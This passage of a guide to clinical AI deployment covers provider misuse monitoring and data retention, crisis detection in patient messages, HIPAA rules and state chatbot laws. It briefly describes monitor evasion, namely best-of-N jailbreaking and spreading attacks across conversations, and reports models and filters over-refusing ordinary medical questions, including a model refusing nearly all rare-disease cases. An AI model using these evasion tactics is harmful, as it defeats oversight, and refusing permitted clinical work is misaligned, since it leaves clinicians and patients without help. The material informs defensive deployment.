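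If the clinic can't rule out a breach, it must write to the patients without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering the leak. Because the leak affects at least 500 people, the clinic must notify HHS within the same period. It must also tell the local news media if more than 500 of the patients live in one state. If the leak happened at the model provider, the provider would have up to 60 days to tell the clinic, although many BAAs set a shorter limit. Under the GDPR, a German clinic would normally have 72 hours to tell its data-protection authority. The United States may add another deadline. A federal rule on reporting cyber incidents reached the White House for review on October 1, 2026, but Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026) notes that the rule's scope is still open.

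Retention periods largely determine how big a leak can be. If a clinic logs 500 full prompts a day, a leak could expose 7,000 prompts if logs are kept for 14 days, or about 550,000 if nobody has cleared them for three years.

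## Safety monitoring by the model provider

A clinic can set short retention periods for its own logs, but it has less control over the copies that a model provider keeps to detect misuse. Providers check prompts and answers for signs of fraud, hacking and other banned uses, and some of those checks require stored text. This became a practical problem for hospitals in 2026, when Anthropic made 30 days of storage a condition of using its most capable models. That year, OpenAI began building a way to run similar checks without holding readable copies itself.

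### Why providers look across many requests

In the simplest check, a classifier, which is a program that sorts text into categories, scans each prompt and answer as the model responds and flags anything that looks dangerous. The provider can then delete the text. This catches a plain request for malware, but not an attacker who spreads the work over several conversations. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect, though either question could also come from a student.

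Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a cruder method called best-of-N jailbreaking, in which the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. A single variation may look like bad typing, but someone who can compare hundreds sent in one afternoon will see what looks like an attack.

Monitoring can also protect the clinic. Its software identifies itself to the provider with a secret key, and anyone who steals the key can send requests in the clinic's name. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists stolen credentials as one kind of misuse that is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. If an account's requests have been about medicines for months and suddenly turn to firewalls, someone new is probably using it.

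### Ordinary monitoring, and how a customer can reduce it

By default, a request to OpenAI's API goes through these steps:

1. The clinic's software sends the prompt, and OpenAI's model answers it.
2. OpenAI creates an abuse monitoring log, which may contain the prompt, the answer and the results of its classifiers.
3. OpenAI deletes the log within 30 days, unless the law requires longer storage or OpenAI reasonably needs the log to protect its services or other people from harm.

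Modified Abuse Monitoring and zero data retention (ZDR) both keep prompts and answers out of this log, except in rare cases involving images and files. Both require OpenAI's approval. A customer that uses either one becomes responsible for making its users follow OpenAI's usage rules and for any moderation and reporting that the law requires, which is substantial work for a portal where thousands of patients can type anything.

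Software still checks every prompt under both settings. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective, points out that OpenAI promises to keep customers' content from its personnel, not from its automated systems. Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results even under zero data retention so that it can enforce its usage policy. A result such as "self-harm, high" wouldn't name a patient, but the clinic may have thought that no trace of the conversation would remain.

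These settings exist only for business customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that zero data retention never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, so a doctor who pastes notes into a personal account gets none of this protection.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic calls a model a "Covered Model" if its abilities, for example in software engineering or cybersecurity, are a large step up from those of earlier models and could do more harm if misused. The term is unrelated to HIPAA's covered entities. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic designated on June 9, 2026, and the 5.1 and 5.2 versions of each, which followed in August and November. Only approved partners can use the Mythos models.

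Anthropic stores prompts and answers for these models for at least 30 days, and automated systems search them for misuse. By default, none of its staff can read them. If the systems flag something, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. The rule also applies when a clinic uses the models through another company's cloud platform, though on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud the stored data stays with the cloud company.

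According to Channel Insider, Anthropic acknowledged in a risk report that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

HIPAA doesn't stand in the way, since it lets business associates store PHI, and Anthropic tells customers with its HIPAA-ready setup that they don't also need ZDR. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* sets out which kinds of account qualify. For its API, the result is a little surprising:

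| Type of API account | Does the BAA cover it? | Can it use Covered Models? |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA-ready | Yes | Yes |
| Regular, with ZDR | Yes | No, unless Anthropic makes an exception |
| Regular, with standard retention | No | Yes |

A hospital that chose zero data retention (ZDR, the middle row), perhaps because it seemed the most private, can easily make a mistake when its developers try Claude Fable 5. The API returns an error with an instruction to enable data retention. Anthropic lets them do so for a single workspace, a separate area within the account, and the requests then succeed. But that workspace now has standard retention, so the BAA no longer covers it, and sending real patient data through it would break HIPAA. The hospital needs a separate HIPAA-ready organisation, because Anthropic doesn't allow ZDR and its HIPAA-ready setup in the same organisation.

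Other hospitals can't use the HIPAA-ready account either, because their own rules are stricter than the law. A hospital may have promised a research partner that no outside company would store its patients' notes, or its security policy may require zero data retention (ZDR) from every AI vendor. Such a hospital has to change its promise or policy, use a less capable Claude model, or go to another company.

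Anthropic temporarily allows eligible customers to use the Fable models with zero data retention (ZDR) for their "own internal business applications". This exception lasts until Anthropic's replacement system is ready, and Anthropic may change or withdraw it. A tool that drafts replies for nurses seems to count as internal, but an assistant that answers patients directly may not, so a hospital should get Anthropic's view in writing before building one that relies on the exception.

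### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On August 19, 2026, in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company previewed a system that looks for patterns across requests while the customer keeps the text. OpenAI began rolling it out on September 22, according to Convective, which also describes the technical guide. For a clinic with ZDR, it works roughly like this:

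1. A classifier flags an exchange, or the system picks it as part of a sample.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the clinic's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft, with a 30-day expiry date. OpenAI keeps an index and a note of where the record is, but no copy.
3. Automated systems examine related exchanges together.
4. If they find a risk, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity. The clinic gets the full alert.
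5. The clinic investigates, using its own records. If it thinks OpenAI has misread legitimate work, it can choose to share the text in an appeal.

If the clinic turns on customer-managed keys, OpenAI can't decrypt the records with its own key alone. OpenAI has also been developing a version in which the company itself stores the encrypted text and the customer controls the keys.

In return, the clinic has to set up the storage, give OpenAI's system access and make sure that no automatic clean-up rule deletes records early. The encrypted records are PHI, so the clinic must include them in its risk analysis and have a BAA with the cloud company that stores them. It also needs someone to answer the alerts who is allowed to read patients' messages. The clinic will hold up to 30 days of the exchanges most likely to interest a court, even if it chose ZDR so that there would be nothing for a court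 to demand.

A harder problem is how a customer can verify that OpenAI's software can read the text but its staff can't. One approach is confidential computing, which runs a program in a part of a machine that the machine's operator can't inspect. Another is remote attestation, in which the machine produces cryptographic evidence of which program it is running. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, argues that such methods give stronger guarantees than a written policy, but lists appeals, security incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are a problem because OpenAI might replace a program after a hospital has checked it.

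In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, similarly thinks the design is entirely feasible but that verifying it is the hard part. He adds that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. Early customers have been more positive. Channel Insider quotes the security chief of Abridge, the AI scribe company, saying that OpenAI's collaboration gave him confidence in the company, though a partner's praise doesn't test whether the system works.

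Anthropic's own replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, is based on the same idea. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers, including some in health care. Customers can keep the monitored data in their own cloud account, under their own keys, and receive the flags themselves. Each protection is optional, so a hospital has to turn on the ones it wants. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the cloud company bills the hospital for storage. In late November 2026, Anthropic still said the system would arrive in phases.

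### OpenAI's right to withdraw zero data retention

OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for Zero Data Retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring for specific customers, such as a clinic, after telling them in writing. It may then apply one of two other settings.

Under Private Retention, OpenAI keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and no person reviews the content unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing "severe risk activity", OpenAI may keep content its classifiers flag, and its staff may read that content. Once OpenAI sets up the account for either option, a customer with a BAA can still send PHI to the covered endpoints.

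OpenAI has kept the power to require storage, so its position is closer to Anthropic's than the publicity suggests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), for example, contrasts OpenAI's zero-retention preview with Anthropic's data-log requirement.

| Arrangement | Where the stored text sits | What the provider's staff may read |
|---|---|---|
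| Anthropic, 30-day retention | With Anthropic or, on some platforms, the cloud company | Flagged content, through logged access |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with all options on | Customer's cloud account | No review by Anthropic staff required |
| OpenAI, ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Customer's cloud account | Type and severity of an alert |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted | Nothing, unless the law requires review |
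| OpenAI, Safety Retention | With OpenAI | Flagged content |

A hospital whose policy requires zero data retention should ask how much notice OpenAI will give before ending it, and should test a second model in advance. Otherwise, if OpenAI ends zero data retention, the hospital could have to either break its own policy or switch the assistant off.

### What providers keep under every arrangement

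OpenAI and Anthropic keep some data regardless of what the customer has signed. Both keep data when the law requires it, including under court orders. OpenAI also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse. Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR) or its HIPAA-ready setup.

Two years is a long time to keep a patient's message, and a hospital's flagged messages are unlikely to be a random sample, because safety classifiers look for dangerous subjects that are common in medicine. A toxicologist may ask what dose of a drug is lethal, a patient may describe an assault, and a laboratory may ask how to grow a dangerous bacterium. A classifier that misclassifies such messages as misuse would flag some of the most sensitive text the hospital sends.

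The same confusion can affect the answers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Fable 5's safeguards could block questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to an older model. Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions. That is an average across all customers, and the rate for an infectious-disease department could be much higher. Before launch, a hospital could send a few hundred typical questions from such departments, using invented patients, and count how many the provider blocks or reroutes.

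### Photographs of children

US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse, but doesn't require them to search for it. OpenAI still scans images and files that customers send with a request. If its software detects possible abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review, even under zero data retention (ZDR).

There are good reasons to photograph an undressed child for paediatric care. A parent may send a picture of a rash through the clinic's portal, a surgeon may document a genital abnormality, and a forensic examiner may photograph injuries after suspected abuse. Nudity alone doesn't make a picture illegal under US federal law; the picture must show sexually explicit conduct or a lascivious display. A classifier, however, receives only the picture and perhaps some text.

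A case from outside the AI industry shows how safety monitoring can seriously harm an innocent user. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. The New York Times reported the following year that Google's software had flagged the images, which his phone had backed up automatically. Google closed his account and reported him. The police found that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore the account.

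A hospital's BAA would not necessarily prevent something similar. To use invented numbers, if a classifier wrongly flagged one clinical photograph in 10,000 and a children's hospital sent 50,000 a year, people at the provider would look at about five photographs of patients each year. The hospital might also lose access to the assistant while it appealed. Screening will probably spread, since OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new detection tool and resources for other developers in November 2026.

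The safest design keeps children's clinical images away from the outside provider. The portal can hold every photograph until a nurse has looked at it, and the assistant can work from the nurse's written description. Images from forensic examinations shouldn't reach a general-purpose assistant. PDFs need the same care, because a referral letter may contain photographs. If a hospital wants a model to read children's clinical images, it should first ask the provider in writing who reviews a flagged image, how quickly, and whom the hospital can call.

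### Whether HIPAA allows storage for monitoring

HIPAA limits a business associate to the uses of health information that its contract allows, and monitoring for hackers isn't obviously part of a service such as drafting a reply about ibuprofen. Providers have two main ways to justify this monitoring.

One exception covers a business associate's "proper management and administration" and its legal responsibilities. The regulations don't define the quoted phrase. Checking for stolen keys fits it easily, since any company has to protect its own service. Searching a clinic's prompts for signs of a spying campaign against somebody else fits less easily, because it mainly protects the public. A provider would answer that a company whose product helps criminals won't run properly for long. The exception is narrower when PHI leaves the provider, because either the law must require the disclosure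 or the recipient must promise to keep the data confidential and report any breach.

The provider can instead make monitoring part of the service. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024), which set its general terms on personal data, defined providing and supporting the service to include "platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring", which OpenAI carried out on the customer's behalf. This wording matters more in Europe because, under the GDPR, a processor that decides for itself why to use personal data becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis, which is hard to find for health data. If monitoring is part of the service a clinic orders, the provider can remain a processor. A German clinic would still have to check whether it needs 30 days of storage to get its letters drafted, and whether everyone who might review a flagged message is bound to secrecy.

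Neither argument clearly covers flagged text after a contract ends. To maintain a two-year hold, the provider would have to argue that it can't feasibly return or destroy the text during an investigation. A hospital large enough to negotiate its own BAA can settle much of this by stating what the provider may monitor, how long it may keep flagged text and who may read it.

### The dispute over retention

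The argument for retention is that some misuse shows up only across many requests. OpenAI also accepts this, and told Axios that it needs some context over time to detect risks. Anthropic adds that it has never trained on business customers' data without their permission, so the retention rule isn't a way to collect training text.

A hospital might reply that its assistant is unlikely to be used as a weapon, because software that offers nurses a fixed list of tasks gives them little chance to write malware. The provider could also detect a careless thief using a stolen key from the number and timing of requests, without reading any of them. But if a thief copied the clinic's usual volume and hours, the provider could detect the misuse only from the content of the requests.

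Critics object to retention because stored prompts could be stolen, or a court could order Anthropic to preserve them, as happened with ChatGPT's logs. A clinic that sends 500 prompts a day would have about 15,000 of them stored at Anthropic at any moment. Forrester warns that "safety monitoring" and "potential government visibility" are now adjacent concepts. Anthropic's access controls and automatic deletion reduce the danger from its own staff and from old data piling up, but they offer much less protection against a court order that arrives before the text is deleted.

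Storing the text with the customer answers most of that objection as it applies to the provider, but the text still exists. Gogia says the companies differ over who holds the evidence. Anthropic's original rule gave it enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. He adds that ZDR moves the investigative work without removing it. A large hospital with its own security team will probably prefer to do that work. A four-doctor practice may have nobody who can configure the storage correctly or read an alert on a Sunday. Its patients' messages could be safer with the provider for 30 days than in a cloud folder the practice set up itself.

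## Moderating conversations with patients

A model provider's misuse checks look for people who abuse the model. They won't reliably tell a clinic that a patient is in danger, so a clinic whose assistant reads patients' messages needs moderation of its own. This involves three separate tasks:

- detecting danger to the patient or to someone else;
- blocking answers that the law or the clinic forbids, such as a new dose that no clinician has approved;
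- telling patients that they are talking to software.

A single filter can't do a good job of detecting crises, screening answers and notifying patients about AI. A crisis detector should accept many false alarms, because someone could die if it misses a suicide threat. An answer filter with as many false alarms would leave patients without help. The notice about AI mostly needs a label and a timer.

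*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes a trial of the mental-health chatbot Woebot, in which software sorted every typed message as on or off topic and steered off-topic ones back to the exercise. A clinic that copies this should check for a crisis before checking the topic. Otherwise, if a patient types "I don't want to wake up tomorrow" in a conversation about back pain, the software could treat the message as off topic and steer the patient back to back pain.

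### Why general filters misfire in medicine

General content filters, like providers' misuse checks, can wrongly flag ordinary medical subjects. The question "How many sertraline tablets are dangerous?" might come from someone who is suicidal or from someone who accidentally took a dose twice. Both need help quickly, which a refusal would not provide.

Content filters can also block doctors' notes. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, a hospital team found that GPT-4's default filter blocked prompts containing language it classed as violent. The team had to replace the filter with a custom configuration.

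Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, compared general filters from OpenAI and NVIDIA with one that the health technology company Verily had built for mental-health crises. They used 1,800 simulated messages, 900 of them crises and 900 about ordinary matters such as appointments, insurance and diet. OpenAI's filter caught 41.9% of the crises and wrongly flagged one ordinary message. NVIDIA's caught 75.9% and wrongly flagged 220. Verily's caught 99.0% and wrongly flagged seven.

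Most of the researchers work for Verily. In the test, 91% of the simulated crisis messages stated the danger directly, and the general filters weren't designed for every category, which included neglect and eating disorders. Another collection had 794 messages that were either harmless or about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's filter caught 88.2% of the crises in that collection. Verily's still caught 98.2%, but it wrongly flagged about 14% of the harmless messages.

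### How often models refuse medical questions

Most models now rarely refuse an ordinary medical question. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on 400 open-ended questions in each of nine languages and found overall refusal rates between 0% and 0.44%. The highest rate for a single language was GPT-4o's 2% in Zulu. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental health conversations, and 18 of the models refused none. Claude Opus 5 refused 1.6%, mostly questions about psychiatric drugs and requests from clinicians about patients. Claude Fable 5 refused 0.5%, all about dementia and related diseases.

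In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026), Fable 5 refused 17.4% of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and 99.4% of 1,122 rare-disease cases. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the exam questions and none of the rare-disease cases. Basic science accounted for 92% of the exam questions that Fable 5 refused. Among the rare diseases, it refused almost all questions about inherited metabolic disorders but answered many about autoimmune disease in adults. When the prompt was reworded to remove its clinical framing, Fable 5 answered only 9% of the cases it had refused.

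Okonkwo and colleagues saw no sign of Fable 5's fallback to an older model in any of the 1,945 refusals they studied. A clinic's software should therefore watch for refusals and pass the question to a second model or a nurse. The newer Fable models may refuse more or less often.

Some developers also have a second model check each answer. *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance* replaced every answer that the checker judged wrong with advice to contact the clinic. Errors by the weakest model, Mistral Large, fell from 31.9% of answers to 10.8%. Errors by the strongest, o3, fell only from 6.5% to 5.2%, and the checker removed just one harmful answer. Switching from Mistral Large to o3 would have removed more errors than adding the checker to Mistral Large did. The study didn't penalise the checker for replacing good answers, so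 patients could lose many of them in practice.

### How often assistants miss a crisis

Missed crises are a more serious problem. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 14 written cases of patients with suicidal thoughts, each in 16 variants. A banner offering the national crisis line appeared for only four of the 14 cases. One case described a 27-year-old man who had thought about "taking a lot of pills". The banner appeared in all 16 variants when the case listed only his symptoms, and in none when it also listed normal blood tests.

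That finding matters for any assistant that uses retrieval, because the software routinely adds test results to the prompt. The crisis detector should run on the patient's own words before the software adds anything from the record.

Patients can also be in danger for reasons other than suicide. In the same study, the tool told patients to wait a day or two in 33 of 64 responses to medical emergencies. Twenty-eight of those errors came from one scenario, a worsening asthma attack. The tool made no such errors in 128 other responses about classic emergencies such as stroke. It seems to have had trouble with patients who were still stable but getting worse. If the patient with the old ulcer mentions black stools, the message should set off an alert even though it contains no emotional language.

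Indirect language is even harder for models to detect. *InvisibleBench* (2025) tested four models on 17 caregiving scenarios. The models detected 18% to 58% of direct statements such as "I want to die", but only 5% to 31% of hints such as "stockpiling pills". The exact figures deserve little weight because a language model did the grading and the results were provisional.

An assistant that detects a crisis also has to respond to it well. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 cases, Gemini in eight and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in four. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that one open model, OLMo-2-32b, seemed to withdraw from users as they disclosed more risk factors.

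OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 met the company's own standards in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. At that rate, a clinic's assistant would still fall short in about one difficult conversation in eleven, so it is safer to run a separate detector and send its alerts to people.

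### From a message to a person

Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, describe a system that a large US telehealth company used for real patients. A clinic could build a similar path:

1. **Classifier.** Software scores every incoming message. The telehealth company first searched for crisis terms, then ran a simple statistical model on the messages that contained any.
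2. **Threshold.** The clinic chooses the score that triggers an alert. The company set it at 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even a message with a very low score reached a person.
3. **Response.** The patient immediately sees a message that staff wrote in advance, with the emergency number and 988, the US suicide and crisis line. The conversation stays open.
4. **Hand-over.** A trained person reads the message, opens the chart and decides whether to phone the patient. If nobody is on duty, the portal has to tell the patient so.
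5. **Record.** The software logs when the alert appeared, who read it and what they decided.

In October 2022, the company's patients sent 102,471 messages, of which 0.55% indicated a real crisis. The system caught 97.5% of these, and two-thirds of its alerts were correct. The typical time before a crisis specialist dealt with a message fell from over nine hours to between 8 and 13 minutes. The system missed some messages because its word list lacked phrases such as "tired of being alive". Staff still read the messages it hadn't flagged, so they dealt with the ones it missed, but later.

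The third step should happen without waiting for the fourth. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a consumer version in which an adult chooses a friend or relative for the company to alert. ChatGPT first tells the user that the company may alert this contact and encourages the user to reach out to them directly. Trained reviewers then look at the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the company tells the contact that self-harm came up but gives no details of the chat.

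### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 messages, 20 of which indicate a true crisis. Its detector catches 95% of the crisis messages (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 98% of the others (its specificity).

- It catches 0.95 × 20 = 19 crises and misses one.
- It wrongly flags 0.02 × 9,980 ≈ 200 other messages.

Staff therefore receive about 219 alerts, of which 19, or 9%, are real. Crises are so rare that even a detector with a small error rate on other messages produces mostly false alerts.

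The next table applies the error rates measured by Nelson and colleagues and by Swaminathan and colleagues to the same 10,000 messages.

| Detector | Crises caught, of 20 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 19 | 200 | 9% |
| OpenAI's general filter | 8 | 11 | 43% |
| NVIDIA's general filter | 15 | 2,440 | Under 1% |
| Verily's crisis filter | 20 | 78 | 20% |
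| The telehealth company's two-stage system | 19 or 20 | 27 | 42% |

Only the last row comes from real patients' messages. OpenAI's filter has the most accurate alerts in the table, but it misses 12 of the 20 crises, so a clinic shouldn't choose a detector by the accuracy of its alerts alone.

Crises may be even rarer than in the example. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, or five in 10,000, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, the example detector would raise about 40 false alarms for each correct one.

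Whether 200 false alarms are acceptable to a clinic depends on what each alert triggers. At 500 messages a day, the 219 alerts would arrive over 20 days, or about 11 a day. A nurse who spent three minutes on each could review a day's alerts in just over half an hour. But if each alert sent police to the patient's home, they would make 200 unnecessary visits. A low threshold is reasonable for showing a phone number or alerting a nurse, but a person should make any decision to send help.

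### When a clinic may warn others

Sending an alert to the patient's own nurse is part of treatment, so HIPAA requires no special permission. The Privacy Rule also allows the clinic to tell the police or a threatened person if it believes in good faith that doing so is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to someone's health or safety. In that case, the recipient must be reasonably able to help prevent the harm, and the disclosure must be consistent with other law and professional ethics.

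HIPAA presumes that a clinic acted in good faith if it relied on its own knowledge or on a credible statement from someone with apparent knowledge or authority. A classifier's score of 0.7 doesn't fit easily into either category, which is another reason for a clinician to read the message first. In 2021 HHS proposed replacing "imminent" with "reasonably foreseeable", so a clinic should check which wording the November 2026 amendments use before writing its protocol. A software company or model provider may disclose only what its BAA allows or the law requires, so it should alert the clinic and leave calling the police to clinicians.

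HIPAA permits a warning about a dangerous patient but doesn't require one, though state law sometimes does. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and he later did. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. California has since limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient communicates a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. The Texas Supreme Court declined to create such a duty in 1999, and some states permit therapists to give warnings but don't require them to.

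These rules bind clinicians, usually in named professions, and an assistant holds no licence. But if a patient types a threat into the portal of a clinic where a therapist works, it is unclear whether the patient has communicated it to the therapist before anyone opens the message. A victim's lawyer could argue that a clinic with a working detector should have known about the threat. The clinic could reply that installing a safety tool shouldn't make it liable for every alert. Legislatures haven't resolved this. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) found that many states had introduced bills on liability for harm from AI tools, but none had passed one that year by the time of the survey. Until the law is clearer, a clinic would be wise to treat a flagged threat as if the patient had said it to a member of staff.

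### Alerts and labels are health data

Once the detector attaches "suicide risk: high" to a patient's account, the label itself is PHI, even if it is wrong, as it would be about 200 times in the example. Someone reading the record years later could mistake a software score for a clinician's judgment.

The telehealth company posted its alerts in Slack, a workplace chat program. Each alert contained the patient's message, identifying numbers and a link to the medical chart. A clinic that did this would need a BAA with the chat company and would have another copy of the patient's information to protect. An alert reveals much less if it contains only a link that staff must log in to open.

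The clinic should store the reviewer's conclusion next to the label, so that anyone who sees "high risk" also sees, for example, "reviewed, patient had misread the leaflet". Billing staff shouldn't see either. If a nurse uses the label to decide about the patient's care, the label probably becomes part of the records that the patient may see and ask to correct. Scores for messages that nobody flagged have little use after testing, so the clinic can delete them quickly.

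Some systems need a record of earlier warning signs, because a question about pills means something different after a message about despair. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns. In the company's tests, the notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. A clinic that keeps similar notes should give them an expiry date and let a clinician correct them.

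### State laws on AI therapy

Several states now regulate what a chatbot may say about mental health. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, lists six with laws aimed at AI therapy: Illinois, Nevada, Utah, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont. The list, on an app company's website, includes only laws Moen could read in an official text. Becker's Behavioral Health (2026) adds Colorado and Maine in *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*.

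| Law | In force | Main duty | Feature it forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 | May 7, 2025 | Mental-health chatbots must disclose that they are AI and may not sell identifiable health data | Notice before first use, after seven days away and whenever a user asks |
| Nevada AB 406 | July 1, 2025 | No AI may claim to be a mental-health provider, or be specifically programmed to act as one | A block on titles such as "counselor"; only administrative tools for therapists |
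| Illinois Public Act 104-0054 | August 1, 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy | A hand-over to a person when a client seeks emotional help |
| Rhode Island S 2197 | June 22, 2026 | Much the same as Illinois | The same hand-over, plus written consent before AI is used on recorded sessions |
| Tennessee SB 1580 | July 1, 2026 | No one may advertise AI as a qualified mental-health professional | A check of marketing text and product names |
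| Colorado's 2026 law | August 12, 2026 | No AI therapy chatbots; limits on therapists' use of AI | Separate settings for therapists in Colorado |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids therapists to let AI have therapeutic conversations with clients, which it defines to include "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress. An assistant on a psychologist's website that replies "That sounds really hard" could break the law, with a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but they need the client's written consent to use it for notes from a recorded session.

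The act also bars therapists from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". A crisis classifier arguably does that, and the act makes no exception for emergencies. A psychologist could argue that software that only searches for phrases and passes messages to a person doesn't detect a mental state, but that argument is weaker for software that scores despair from 0 to 1. The act's definition of licensed professionals excludes physicians, so this ban doesn't apply to a family doctor.

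Connecticut, by contrast, has required chatbot operators since October 1, 2026 to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and signs of self-harm, according to Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations*. The two states' laws apply to different people, but a company that sells one product to therapists in Illinois and to the public in Connecticut may need two versions of its detector.

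Under the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), a company that breaks the rules on claims and programming risks a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation, while a therapist or psychiatrist who uses AI directly in a patient's care faces professional discipline. Clinicians may use AI to organise session notes but must check the notes for accuracy themselves.

Utah allows mental-health chatbots but regulates how they behave. A company may not use what people type to choose which products to advertise to them, although the Utah Code (2025) lets the chatbot recommend a licensed therapist. Fines can reach $2,500 per violation. A company can defend itself by showing, among other things, that it followed a written safety policy filed with the state (Mondaq, *Utah enacts AI amendments targeted at mental health chatbots and generative AI*).

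### Telling patients that they are talking to software

AB 3030, one of three California laws on this, has been in force since January 1, 2025. It requires a clinic's AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information to include a notice that AI generated them and instructions for reaching a person. In an online chat, the notice must stay visible throughout. AB 3030 is the only one of the three laws that exempts messages a licensed provider has read and reviewed. To use the exemption, the clinic should log who reviewed each draft. The automatic crisis reply goes out unreviewed, but AB 3030 probably doesn't apply if staff wrote the text in advance, because AI didn't generate it.

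AB 489, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids words and design features that falsely imply that a licensed person is providing the care or advice. An assistant called "Dr Maya" and pictured in a white coat would risk violating the law.

SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), the operator must disclose that the chatbot isn't human, have a protocol for mental-health crises, and give minors extra protection, including regular breaks. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, with further duties from July 1, 2027. It probably covers a wellness companion that asks about the user's day every evening, but not a clinic's tool for questions about medicines. Orrick warns that companies that license a chatbot from someone else may not know everything it can do.

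New York's law took effect slightly earlier. Since November 5, 2025, it has required companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and to give notice at the start of each conversation and every three hours, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI laws target companion AI and mental health*. According to WashU Law, Oregon's and Washington's companion-chatbot laws take effect on January 1, 2027, and Idaho's and Nebraska's chatbot laws on July 1, 2027.

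The newest laws focus on children. In October 2026, New York banned a dozen "unsafe" features for users under 18, including chatbots that pretend to be human or encourage self-harm. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that companies must also verify users' ages, with at least one method that doesn't rely on government identification, and comply by January 1, 2027. California's September 2026 law requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and undergo an independent audit, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. A hospital that offers a companion-style chatbot to teenage patients would need to check both laws.

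The federal government may challenge some of these laws. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force as part of an effort to curb state AI regulation, the ABA Journal reports. But an executive order doesn't repeal a state law, so companies still have to comply unless Congress or a court intervenes.

A company that serves several states can meet most of the notice rules with one design: a permanent "AI assistant" label, a notice at the start of every conversation, a reminder every three hours and an honest answer whenever someone asks whether they are talking to a person. The software should control the first three, since a model might omit them in a long conversation. Developers can test the fourth with questions that don't mention AI, such as "Are you the nurse I saw on Tuesday?"

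## Training and fine-tuning on patient records

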